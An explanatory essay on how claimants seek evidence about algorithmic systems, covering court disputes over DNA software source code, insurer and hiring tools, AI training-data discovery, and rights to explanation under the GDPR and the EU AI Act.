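Cen and colleagues collected disputes of this kind. They started with cases they already knew and others from a law casebook and news reports, then followed citations and searched legal databases with AI tools, because many rulings on evidence never appear in a published judgment. The resulting collection illustrates the arguments companies make, but it favours prominent disputes and can't be used to estimate how often the arguments succeed. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting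 AI*, examined 43 public disputes about AI and identified six ways institutions respond, one of which is using opacity to avoid scrutiny.

The objections in Cen and colleagues' catalogue come down to these:

- A general description of the method is enough, or the developer's own studies already show that the system works.
- A person made the decision, so the system hardly matters.
- The material is a trade secret, or would expose users' private data.
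- Producing it would take too much work, or nobody kept it.

The rules on dismissal and discovery can together leave a claimant needing evidence in order to obtain it. Suppose a rejected job applicant suspects the employer's software of discriminating by age. She must describe facts that make this plausible, or the judge will dismiss her claim before discovery starts. If the claim proceeds, she must explain why she needs the software's records, but the best explanation is in those records. Cen and colleagues use the term "privatisation of proof" for this situation, in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification that only the evidence would supply.

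Plaintiffs can sometimes support their claims with facts from outside the company. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. A California judge thought the speed and pattern of his rejections made automated screening plausible.

### DNA software and its source code

The longest of these disputes is over TrueAllele, a program for analysing crime-scene DNA sold by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. A swab from a gun may hold DNA from several people. A laboratory measures the DNA at a set of positions, called loci, where people differ. When the mixture contains little DNA, the laboratory often can't tell which measurements belong to whom, and some may be missing or come from contamination. TrueAllele simulates possible explanations for the measurements and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many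 times more probable the measurements are if the suspect contributed DNA than if an unrelated person did.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court overturned an order to give the defence the source code of the program TrueAllele. The defence expert had shown that she understood the method, and published articles and patents described it, so the judges saw no particular need for the code. By this reasoning, the better an expert understands a program, the weaker her claim to inspect its code. The court also relied on studies by Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

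A court in New Jersey took the opposite view six years later. Police had arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City and found a revolver along the route he had taken. The DNA on it was too poor for ordinary analysis, but TrueAllele linked it to Pickett. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) recounts that Perlin testified for two days about the program's reliability, and the trial judge then refused the defence full access to the code. The appeal judges reversed that decision and held that a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code, bug reports, change logs and test records under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. A trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how to protect the company's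 property, and any other relevant factors.

The prosecution had cited 36 validation studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those. None examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The prosecution also cited earlier rulings, which the judges called a "house of cards". A Pennsylvania court had accepted TrueAllele in 2012 based on two studies that Perlin had co-written, and later courts had cited that decision without looking further.

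The main development since *Chubbs* concerned another program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered the office to release the code in 2016. Reviewers found that FST dropped a locus when the DNA variants found there made up more than 97 per cent of those in a population. The software did not notify users when it did this, and neither the publications about FST nor its validation records mentioned it. Experts who advised the New Jersey court said that dropping loci this way tended to exaggerate the evidence of guilt. The medical examiner later phased FST out.

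For example, suppose that three loci give likelihood ratios of 100, 50 and 0.5, where a ratio below 1 points away from the suspect. Multiplied together, they give 2,500. Without the last locus, the result is 5,000, and the printed report would not show that the omission had doubled the combined ratio against the suspect.

The New Jersey judges also relied on a weaker example, coding errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. They conceded that testing, not reading the code, had first exposed those errors. STRmix (2021) complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed its software, and Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021) reported that prosecutors had asked the court to reconsider, saying it had used incorrect information. The FST finding did not depend on the disputed account of STRmix. Cen and colleagues report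 that when the case returned to the trial court, the judge ordered Cybergenetics to produce its code under a protective order, and the parties continued to dispute the terms.

*Pickett* remains unusual. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to TrueAllele's code, and judges declined to compel disclosure in 21. Some states admit scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accept the method, while other courts apply the *Daubert* test, under which the judge also considers whether the method can be tested and how often it errs. Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of test makes little difference, but only four of the 24 proceedings fell under *Daubert*, and one of those ended in disclosure, which is too few cases to compare the tests. The 21 refusals are also not separate assessments of the software, since many courts relied on the same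 earlier decisions.

In all three proceedings that ended in disclosure, the defence could cite errors that independent reviewers had found in similar software. A defendant therefore had the best chance of seeing TrueAllele's code after another court had ordered the disclosure of a different program's code.

### What code adds to a published method

A published method leaves programmers many choices, such as how to treat faint signals, how much contamination to allow for and which loci to count. Two programs based on the same article can therefore give different likelihood ratios for the same swab, and either may also contain coding errors. The source code shows which choices the programmers made and whether they followed the article.

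Validation studies can't fully replace this check. The version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited. A program can also work on every sample in a study and fail on another that triggers a different part of the code. Laboratories can test whether a program gives high ratios to the real contributors to mixtures they have prepared. But nobody has an independent measurement of the right ratio for a crime-scene swab, so an expert who sees only "one million" can't tell whether it should have been ten thousand.

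Perlin argued that the code was of little practical use because it had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the code and use the bug reports and change logs to find the parts that mattered, rather than read every line. The prosecution had a better point when it noted that professional guidelines for this kind of software call for testing and do not require code review. But a defendant has reason to want both, because testing is good at finding wrong results on the samples tested, while reading the code can expose a rule that nobody disclosed, as with FST.

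These arguments apply only partly to machine learning, because programmers don't write a trained network's rules into its code. Someone challenging a hiring model would usually learn more by testing it on selected applications or examining its past results than by reading its source code.

### "The tool only advises"

Companies can avoid the question of how a system works by arguing that it made no decisions. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The insurer used nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

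Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let this estimate replace doctors' judgment, although it had promised in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would decide. UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only a guide. According to company documents described by Potter, the target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. If managers enforced that target, staff had little freedom to depart from the estimate.

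The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, and Cen and colleagues repeat this figure in places as if it were established. The figure is the alleged share of appeals that patients won, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If so, out of 100,000 patients whom UnitedHealth refused, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal. The allegation can't replace a random sample of refusals, but it is a good reason to examine one.

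In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery into two stages. The plaintiffs would first have received evidence only about whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their own cases. They would have received evidence about other patients only if the lawsuit survived another attempt to end it. The judge refused, partly because many of the requests were relevant to both stages. Cofone reports that in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal policies, training materials, employees' performance records and documents about its AI review board. According to Cen and colleagues' case table, the plaintiffs did not get the source code, data and rules they had requested. The performance records may well be more useful than those materials for establishing who made the decisions, because they can show what happened to employees who departed from the prediction.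 The lawsuit was still pending in late September 2026, when Potter also described similar suits against Humana and Cigna.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black policyholders, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, allege that State Farm's software subjects Black customers to more scrutiny when they make home insurance claims. They cite a survey of about 800 policyholders in which Black claimants were 39 per cent more likely to have to send extra paperwork. State Farm acknowledged using almost two dozen automated tools but said that employees handled each claim individually. This matters because the Supreme Court ruled in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) that separate decisions by individual managers do not by themselves amount to a common practice that people can challenge in a class action.

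The court first limited discovery mainly to identifying the tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages, but its lawyers objected that questions about how the tools worked were out of scope. State Farm then asked the court to consider the class action on that record, which contained no data on individual claims. In June 2025 the judge refused and ordered discovery to continue, and it was still under way in spring 2026. If the missing data showed that employees handled claims much the same way whatever the tools recommended, State Farm's account would be more convincing. If it showed that they nearly always followed the recommendations, the plaintiffs would have evidence of a common practice, although staff might also have agreed with a tool because it was right.

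The same argument succeeded in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a challenge to the refusal of a study permit. Immigration officers had used Chinook, the spreadsheet tool whose files the government deleted every day. The government said Chinook merely displayed information from another database. The Federal Court accepted this and did not require the government to produce the spreadsheets, the officer's working notes or a risk score, which the applicants had never received. The judge said daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" but ordered no change.

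A display tool can still influence a decision. The applicants' lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, pointed out in related litigation that Chinook offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal. Officers have to contact an applicant whose honesty they doubt, but they can refuse for insufficient evidence without doing so. If the menu makes "insufficient evidence" the easy choice, some applicants may lose their chance to reply. Nobody has proved that this happens. Testing it would require records of what officers saw and chose, and the routine deletions destroy some of those records.

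### "We only supply the software"

Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says that Workday's software helped reject him for more than a hundred jobs. Workday does not employ the people who hire through its software, and it compares its Candidate Skills Match tool to a spreadsheet that follows instructions. In July 2024 the judge let Mobley argue that employers had handed part of their hiring work to Workday, which would make it their agent under discrimination law. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. The case was still in discovery in spring 2026, and nobody had yet proved discrimination.

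When the plaintiffs asked for data Workday had used to evaluate the tool for bias, the company replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The plaintiffs pointed to Workday's own fact sheet, in which the company said it had tested the tool statistically for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted Workday's statement without further inquiry. The label should not have settled the matter, because anyone can count whom a tool rejects, whether it is an algorithm or a model. Workday also claimed legal privilege for audits its lawyers had directed, and said it no longer had access to the data behind them. The judge asked for more argument on that point.

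The most useful evidence would be the results for real applicants. If the software advanced 200 of 1,000 younger applicants but only 100 of 1,000 older ones, older applicants would be advancing at half the rate. Workday said the records of these results belonged to its customers, even though they were on its servers, and customers who received demands for them referred the plaintiffs back to Workday. The company instead offered training data, which might show what the software learned about skills but not which applicants it rejected.

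Another supplier has won with a similar defence. CoreLogic's tenant-screening tool flagged Mikhail Arroyo over a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. The landlord had set the tool to hide the details from its leasing staff, who saw only that a record existed. After a trial, the court rejected the housing discrimination claims against CoreLogic. A federal appeal court upheld the decision in 2026 because it did not regard CoreLogic as the legal cause of the landlord's refusal. The plaintiffs never obtained the matching code. The code might not have changed the result, since the landlord had chosen the settings, but evidence of how those settings limited the staff was relevant to whether anyone had exercised real judgment.

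### "Too secret, too private or too burdensome"

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train language models. OpenAI treated the composition of its training data as commercially sensitive and let the plaintiffs' lawyers search it only on computers that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of work, the lawyers lost programs and search results from one machine. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the lawyers' use of the system. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not reliably use it to trace articles.

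The newspapers then tried to make OpenAI admit or deny copying each work, which OpenAI said amounted to almost 500 million questions. The parties agreed on a search for web addresses and matching six-word sequences. This takes much less work than asking about every article, but it can miss a paraphrase or a short excerpt republished elsewhere.

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, to see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI had a stronger objection to this request, because the logs contain private conversations of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The parties later agreed that from 26 September OpenAI would only have to keep a narrower set. In December the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. A sample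 this large can reveal even rare copying. If ChatGPT copied a passage in one conversation out of 100,000, 20 million conversations would contain about 200 examples, while 20,000 would probably contain none. People may still identify themselves in what they write, so limits on who reads the logs are necessary even after anonymisation.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models. Meta kept the mix of its training data secret for competitive reasons. A judge ordered it to hand over some data used to adjust the models after their main training, but not the larger raw collection from which Meta had selected such data. The judge found the request for the raw collection disproportionate, relying on a passage in Meta's technical paper that called the collection "massive". Meta had written that passage to explain why it preferred a small,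 carefully chosen dataset, not to estimate how much work it would take to hand over the raw collection.

Later discoveries made Meta's other assurances about its records look unreliable. A company witness had testified that Meta could find no evidence of what it had downloaded, but in April 2025 Meta produced a former employee's download logs. The authors also learned by chance, from a link in a document, of an internal database that Meta had never searched. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, because the authors had not shown harm to the market for their work. Cen and colleagues suggest that the incomplete record contributed to this result. It may have, but a list of training data would not by itself have proved lost sales. The court allowed more discovery in November 2025, and a separate claim about distributing the books was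 continuing in March 2026.

A party can also make a request for evidence look more burdensome by choosing a slow way to meet it. In litigation over MiDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud, the state agency proposed to open claimants' records screen by screen, print them and scan the pages. Lawyers for the contractors who built the system replied that a single database query could export the same information. The judge wanted to hear from technical experts on both sides before deciding, which is more sensible than accepting either side's estimate.

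Lost evidence is harder to deal with than withheld evidence. A company must normally preserve relevant records once it can expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic evidence after that, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. Courts usually don't penalise routine deletion this way if it happened before anyone complained.

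### Access that protects what is secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and Cybergenetics could lose a real advantage if they obtained its code. A protective order can deal with this risk without preventing the review. In *Pickett* both sides proposed to exclude experts with a commercial interest in a competing product, but their other terms differed:

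| | Cybergenetics' first proposal | Defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Working with the code | View it on an isolated computer, without running it | Use the software needed to inspect it on an isolated computer |
| Notes | Handwritten only, to be surrendered | Inspection notes, with extracts or screenshots for the report |
| Safeguards | A company supervisor and constant video recording | Use in this case only, with court filings under seal |
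| Penalty for a leak | Automatic $1 million fine and responsibility for all losses | Civil and criminal sanctions |

The company later dropped its demand for the notes, but its remaining terms hampered the expert, who needed to run the code and consult specialists in biology and statistics. The defence's terms restricted the use of the code just as clearly but let the expert do this work.

Sometimes the claimant's expert can test a system without receiving its code. In a supervised test, the expert chooses the inputs, the company runs them on its own computers, and both sides record the results. Workday could run pairs of applications that differed only in signs of age, such as graduation dates. The parties would have to confirm that the test used the same version of the software that had screened the applicants, with each employer's settings. The test might reveal a difference in treatment,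 but the actual rejection rates would have to come from past results.

For large collections, a judge can order a sample before deciding whether the rest is worth the cost. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, the court ordered a sample of emails from old backup tapes, then made the employee who wanted them pay part of the cost of restoring more. Some evidence needs little protection. Cofone points out that disclosing the share of nH Predict refusals that patients appealed, and the share they won, would not reveal any code.

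Cen and colleagues build on such substitutions in a three-part test for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. In either case the request fails. Next, the judge compares the requested access with a baseline, the minimum needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline.

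Finally, the company may offer another form of access, provided that it serves the same purpose and has no worse a ratio.

The baseline is a useful idea because it guarantees a claimant something, and a company can't defeat it just by saying "trade secret". The formula works less well. The researchers measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to obtain equivalent access, and risk by the company's possible loss and how likely it is. With invented figures for a hiring case, the results could be:

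| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model and a sample of applications | $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | Baseline |
| Records of past scores and rejections | $300,000 | $100,000 | 3 | Fails |
| A complete copy of the model | $100 million | $20 million | 5 | Passes |

The records of past rejections fail the test even though they are probably the best evidence of discrimination and worth more than the risk. The copy of the model passes because it was expensive to build, regardless of its value as evidence. Cen and colleagues expect judges to refuse access to a model's internal numbers in a similar copyright example, but their own measure of benefit would support granting it. A better test would be how much the material is likely to help decide the disputed fact.

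The first step also brings back the circular problem that the test is supposed to solve, because a judge often can't know whether full access would prove a claim until somebody has looked. It would be better to start with a small sample or a supervised test of the system, then widen access if the results justify it.

The last step is more useful in practice because it makes the company propose a workable alternative instead of only objecting. If a company considers every form of disclosure too dangerous, Cen and colleagues would let it keep its secret and accept an adverse inference, meaning the jury could assume that the hidden evidence would have helped the claimant.

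## Answering requests for an explanation under the GDPR

In the European Union, people can often request information directly from a company, without having to sue and get a court to order discovery. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives them rights against any controller, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller normally has a month to answer a request. If it made an automated decision about the person asking, it also has to provide information about how it made the decision. A company with an opaque model may be tempted to reply that nobody can explain the model.

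### What the GDPR requires

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require controllers to tell people about automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

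These duties cover, at a minimum, the decisions described in Article 22, which are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or they have explicitly consented. Even when the decision relies on a contract or consent, they can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

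None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71, which is not binding, mentions one, listing the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have.

### The academic dispute

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the new law would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied this the following year. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital. They also argued that a controller has to give the information in Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so it can describe only how the system works in general. Because Article 15 uses the same words, they thought it probably required no more. They called this a limited "right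 to be informed", under which a bank would have to tell applicants that it considers income and credit history, but not why it refused one of them.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed with this reading of the law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they argued that the rights in combination required explanation in practice. Information is hardly "meaningful" to someone who wants to contest a decision if it doesn't help them do so. Selbst and Powles also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because anyone who knows a system's inputs and exactly how it treats them can work out the result. This reasoning holds for a points-based scorecard but is much less helpful with a neural network, where a general description may reveal almost nothing about one applicant.

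In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy": most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation even if they get one. They put more hope in duties that do not depend on individual complaints, such as assessing a system's risks before using it. The Court of Justice has since settled much of the argument over what the law requires, but its rulings do little to address this practical objection.

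### When a score is itself a decision

After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how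 the agency had calculated the score.

The ruling limits the defence that a tool's output is only advice, but its effect depends on evidence about how lenders use the score. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, the score plainly decides most cases. If it refuses 60 of every 100 after its staff consider other documents, the scoring agency can reasonably argue that people made the decisions, and the Court did not set a percentage that separates the two cases.

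The judges also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if the person does not object. A controller therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it can automate such a decision, even if it can explain the result well.

### A refused €10 contract

The fullest ruling on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more.

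In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts that CK had learned little more than that Dun & Bradstreet gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The company had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the operator had received an assessment that she was not creditworthy enough for a payment of €10 a month.

In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert, who thought the company had to disclose at least:

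- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required that much disclosure.

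The judges began with the wording, which varies between the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian one that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones that it should be important. The judges decided that it should be all three. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words meaning "procedure" and "principles". The judges then reasoned from the law's purpose that, because people cannot properly contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it, Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, and goes well beyond the general description that Wachter and her colleagues thought the law required.

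The controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. The Court ruled that neither merely sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor describing every step of the process meets this requirement. In CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to explain how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is in substance a counterfactual explanation.

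The ruling leaves some room for the expert's list. The judges objected to complex formulas sent without explanation, but a credit score may be a simple sum of points. If a company gives 12 points for one age band and 7 for another, a table of points may be the clearest explanation. But the judgment does not clearly entitle CK to the formula as well as a plain explanation, so she might not be able to have her own expert examine the formula.

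### Trade secrets and checking the answer

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

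The company therefore no longer decides for itself whether its interest in secrecy outweighs the person's rights. But the procedure takes time, data protection authorities have many other duties, and the Court set no deadline for weighing the two. A company that does not want to explain a decision could send every request to the authority and wait.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the company's account of its system was true. The judges answered only in part. She can use her right to a copy of her personal data to check that the data are correct, and the company must explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it sent her. The judges did not say that she must receive enough information to test the explanation herself. The words "actually applied" mean that a false account breaks the law, but she may need an authority or a court to find out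 that it is false.

### What remains of "too complex to explain"

The Court held that the complexity of the operations cannot relieve a controller of its duty to provide an explanation. Complexity still affects what the explanation has to contain, because a controller does not have to trace a result through every layer of a neural network.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a controller can meet the duty with a model it doesn't fully understand. Suppose a phone company uses a neural network that requires a score of 50, and a customer scores 44. The company can list the data it used, then change one item at a time and run the model again:

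| Change to the customer's record | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | Refused |
| Five years at the same address instead of one | 52 | Accepted |
| A former flatmate's unpaid bill removed | 56 | Accepted |
| Male instead of female | 51 | Accepted |

The customer can do little about the first change except wait four years. If the unpaid bill was never hers, the result of removing it gives her strong grounds to have the decision reversed. The last row would be evidence of unlawful discrimination, since EU law restricts treating men and women differently when selling services.

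All of these changes fit the Court's suggestion, and the Court did not specify which ones a controller has to report. A company that mentions only the address might appear to comply while leaving out everything that could embarrass it. The customer would be better protected if she could choose some of the changes herself. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation may include limited access to the model so that people can test other inputs. This argument fits the Court's reasoning well, because people need such tests to contest a decision.

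They also suggest that the law may entitle people to know how much their results would vary between equally good models. This right is harder to derive from the text. They rely on recital 71, under which controllers should minimise the risk of errors, but the Court's test concerns what the controller "actually applied", not the other models it could have trained.

A lender that lets a large language model make the decision has a harder task because the model's answers can vary. The lender would have to repeat each test many times and report, for example, that the model accepted the applicant in 3 of 20 runs with the real data and in 18 of 20 with a longer credit history. If the results are too erratic even for such a report, the lender cannot fulfil its duty to explain. Freiesleben and colleagues write that it may then be questionable whether anyone should automate the decision at all.

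### Whether these explanations are a fiction

Some researchers think this approach gives people a false sense of protection. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" in which companies comply on paper but customers learn nothing they can use. *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) describes explanation rights as reassuring but misleading, because lawyers expect causes and justifications, which most modern machine learning cannot meaningfully provide.

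Górski's argument depends on the difference between reaching a decision and justifying it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, but nobody expects a description of the judge's brain activity. Nor can the judge simply report that an expert witness recommended the result. Górski thinks a bank should likewise have to justify a refusal from the facts of the case, the law and the contract, even if an agency's model produced the score. European data protection authorities already take a similar approach. Their guidelines advise controllers to explain which categories of data they used, why these are relevant, how they built any profile and how they used it in the decision.

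As evidence, Górski cites earlier experiments in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of common explanation methods, such as a text with the influential passages highlighted. These experiments are a good reason not to send such output to customers, but they are weaker evidence against sending a plain sentence such as "we would have accepted you without this unpaid bill". The Court has already ruled out sending a customer only a formula.

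The proposed remedy also has a serious weakness, which is that a bank could write a persuasive justification based on a short credit history when its model had relied on the applicant's postcode. Human judges can rationalise too, but appeal courts at least review the reasons they give. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, constrained by logical rules, and intends to work on this. But a justification is useful only if somebody has checked it against what the scoring model did. Without that check, language models could make false justifications easier to believe.

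Citing Edwards and Veale, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* raises another complaint, that the law does not require explanations to be faithful to the model. This was a fair reading in 2017, but since *Dun & Bradstreet* an explanation has to describe what the controller actually applied. People still lack an easy way to check whether it does.

The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues are a better reason for doubt. The Court wants explanations to help people contest decisions, but according to these proofs, the kind it suggests cannot by itself show that the decision was a mistake. However, their paper deliberately leaves out discrimination. An applicant who learns that her sex changed the result has a legal argument even if the model predicts repayment perfectly. It would be fairer to call the explanations incomplete than fictional, since much of their value depends on what else the applicant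 can get, especially a copy of the data.

The ruling has not made the duty easy to apply. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* reports that the Dutch data protection authority drafted 31 pages of guidance on the duty and invited comments until 26 May 2026.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Taxi drivers who worked through the Uber and Ola apps brought some of the first important cases about these rights, supported by a British drivers' union. Some wanted to know how the companies distributed trips and set pay, and others why Uber had closed their accounts over alleged fraud.

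In March 2021 an Amsterdam court rejected most of the claims. It accepted that Uber's staff had been involved in closing the accounts, so the decisions were not solely automated. But it ordered Ola to explain one system, which deducted money from drivers for trips it classified as invalid.

The Amsterdam court of appeal largely reversed this in April 2023. It found that the human involvement in some of the account closures was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge, and the drivers had no chance to tell their side. The companies argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help people evade their fraud checks. The judges thought this could not justify denying a driver an explanation for losing work. They ordered Uber to explain automated decisions about trips and fares, and Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles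 and fraud probability scores.

Winning such a case does not guarantee an adequate explanation. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had still not adequately explained its decisions to two drivers, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties. A large company may be willing to pay that much to keep its methods secret, but the penalty was far more than a single driver could have earned from the account in that time.

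The rulings also leave open how specific an explanation must be. Górski reads one of them as requiring only the weight that each factor has across all cases, not its role in the individual case. A driver might then learn that cancelled trips usually count for 30 per cent of a fraud score, but not whether they affected his own. Such a reply should no longer be enough after *Dun & Bradstreet*, because the Court requires an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism.

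In the Amsterdam judgments, the court assessed the claim that a person had made the decision by examining what the reviewers knew and did. This matters because the strong right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, so a company that can no longer cite complexity as a reason not to explain has an incentive to add a reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends.

### False statements that OpenAI said it could not correct

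Some complaints about opacity do not involve decisions. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT, which had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that blocking answers to certain questions about the man would also block other information about him.

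Noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He had committed no crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. Noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision on whether OpenAI's plea is valid.

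The right to an explanation of a decision does not help much here, because a chatbot's false sentence is not normally an automated decision about the person. The complaints rely mainly on Article 5, which requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16, which gives people a right to have false data corrected. These rights suit a database, where a clerk can change a date, but a language model has no entry for Holmen that anyone can edit. Its statements about him result from a vast number of parameters that also affect its other answers.

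OpenAI is therefore probably right that it cannot correct a fact in a model as it would correct a record. But a developer has other ways to prevent a false statement. It can filter answers, make the system consult reliable sources, train the model further or have it decline to answer questions about private individuals. Each option has drawbacks. A filter may suppress true information, further training may not work for every wording of a question, and removing a public figure from all answers would deprive readers of information they have good reason to want. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the harm of the false statement, and they are much less serious when the statement accuses a private person of murder.

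In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority required OpenAI to let people have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI added a way to request erasure and said that correction was not possible at the time. In May 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities wrote that companies cannot use technical impossibility to excuse a failure to comply with the GDPR. The task force's report is not a court judgment, and taken literally it could make any model that sometimes invents facts about people unlawful. The Italian approach is more workable because it accepts that correction may be impossible and requires erasure instead.

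### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, which applies even when a person makes the final decision. Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure.

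| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision |
| Human involvement | The duty to explain arises mainly if there was no meaningful involvement | A person may have taken the decision |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
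| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

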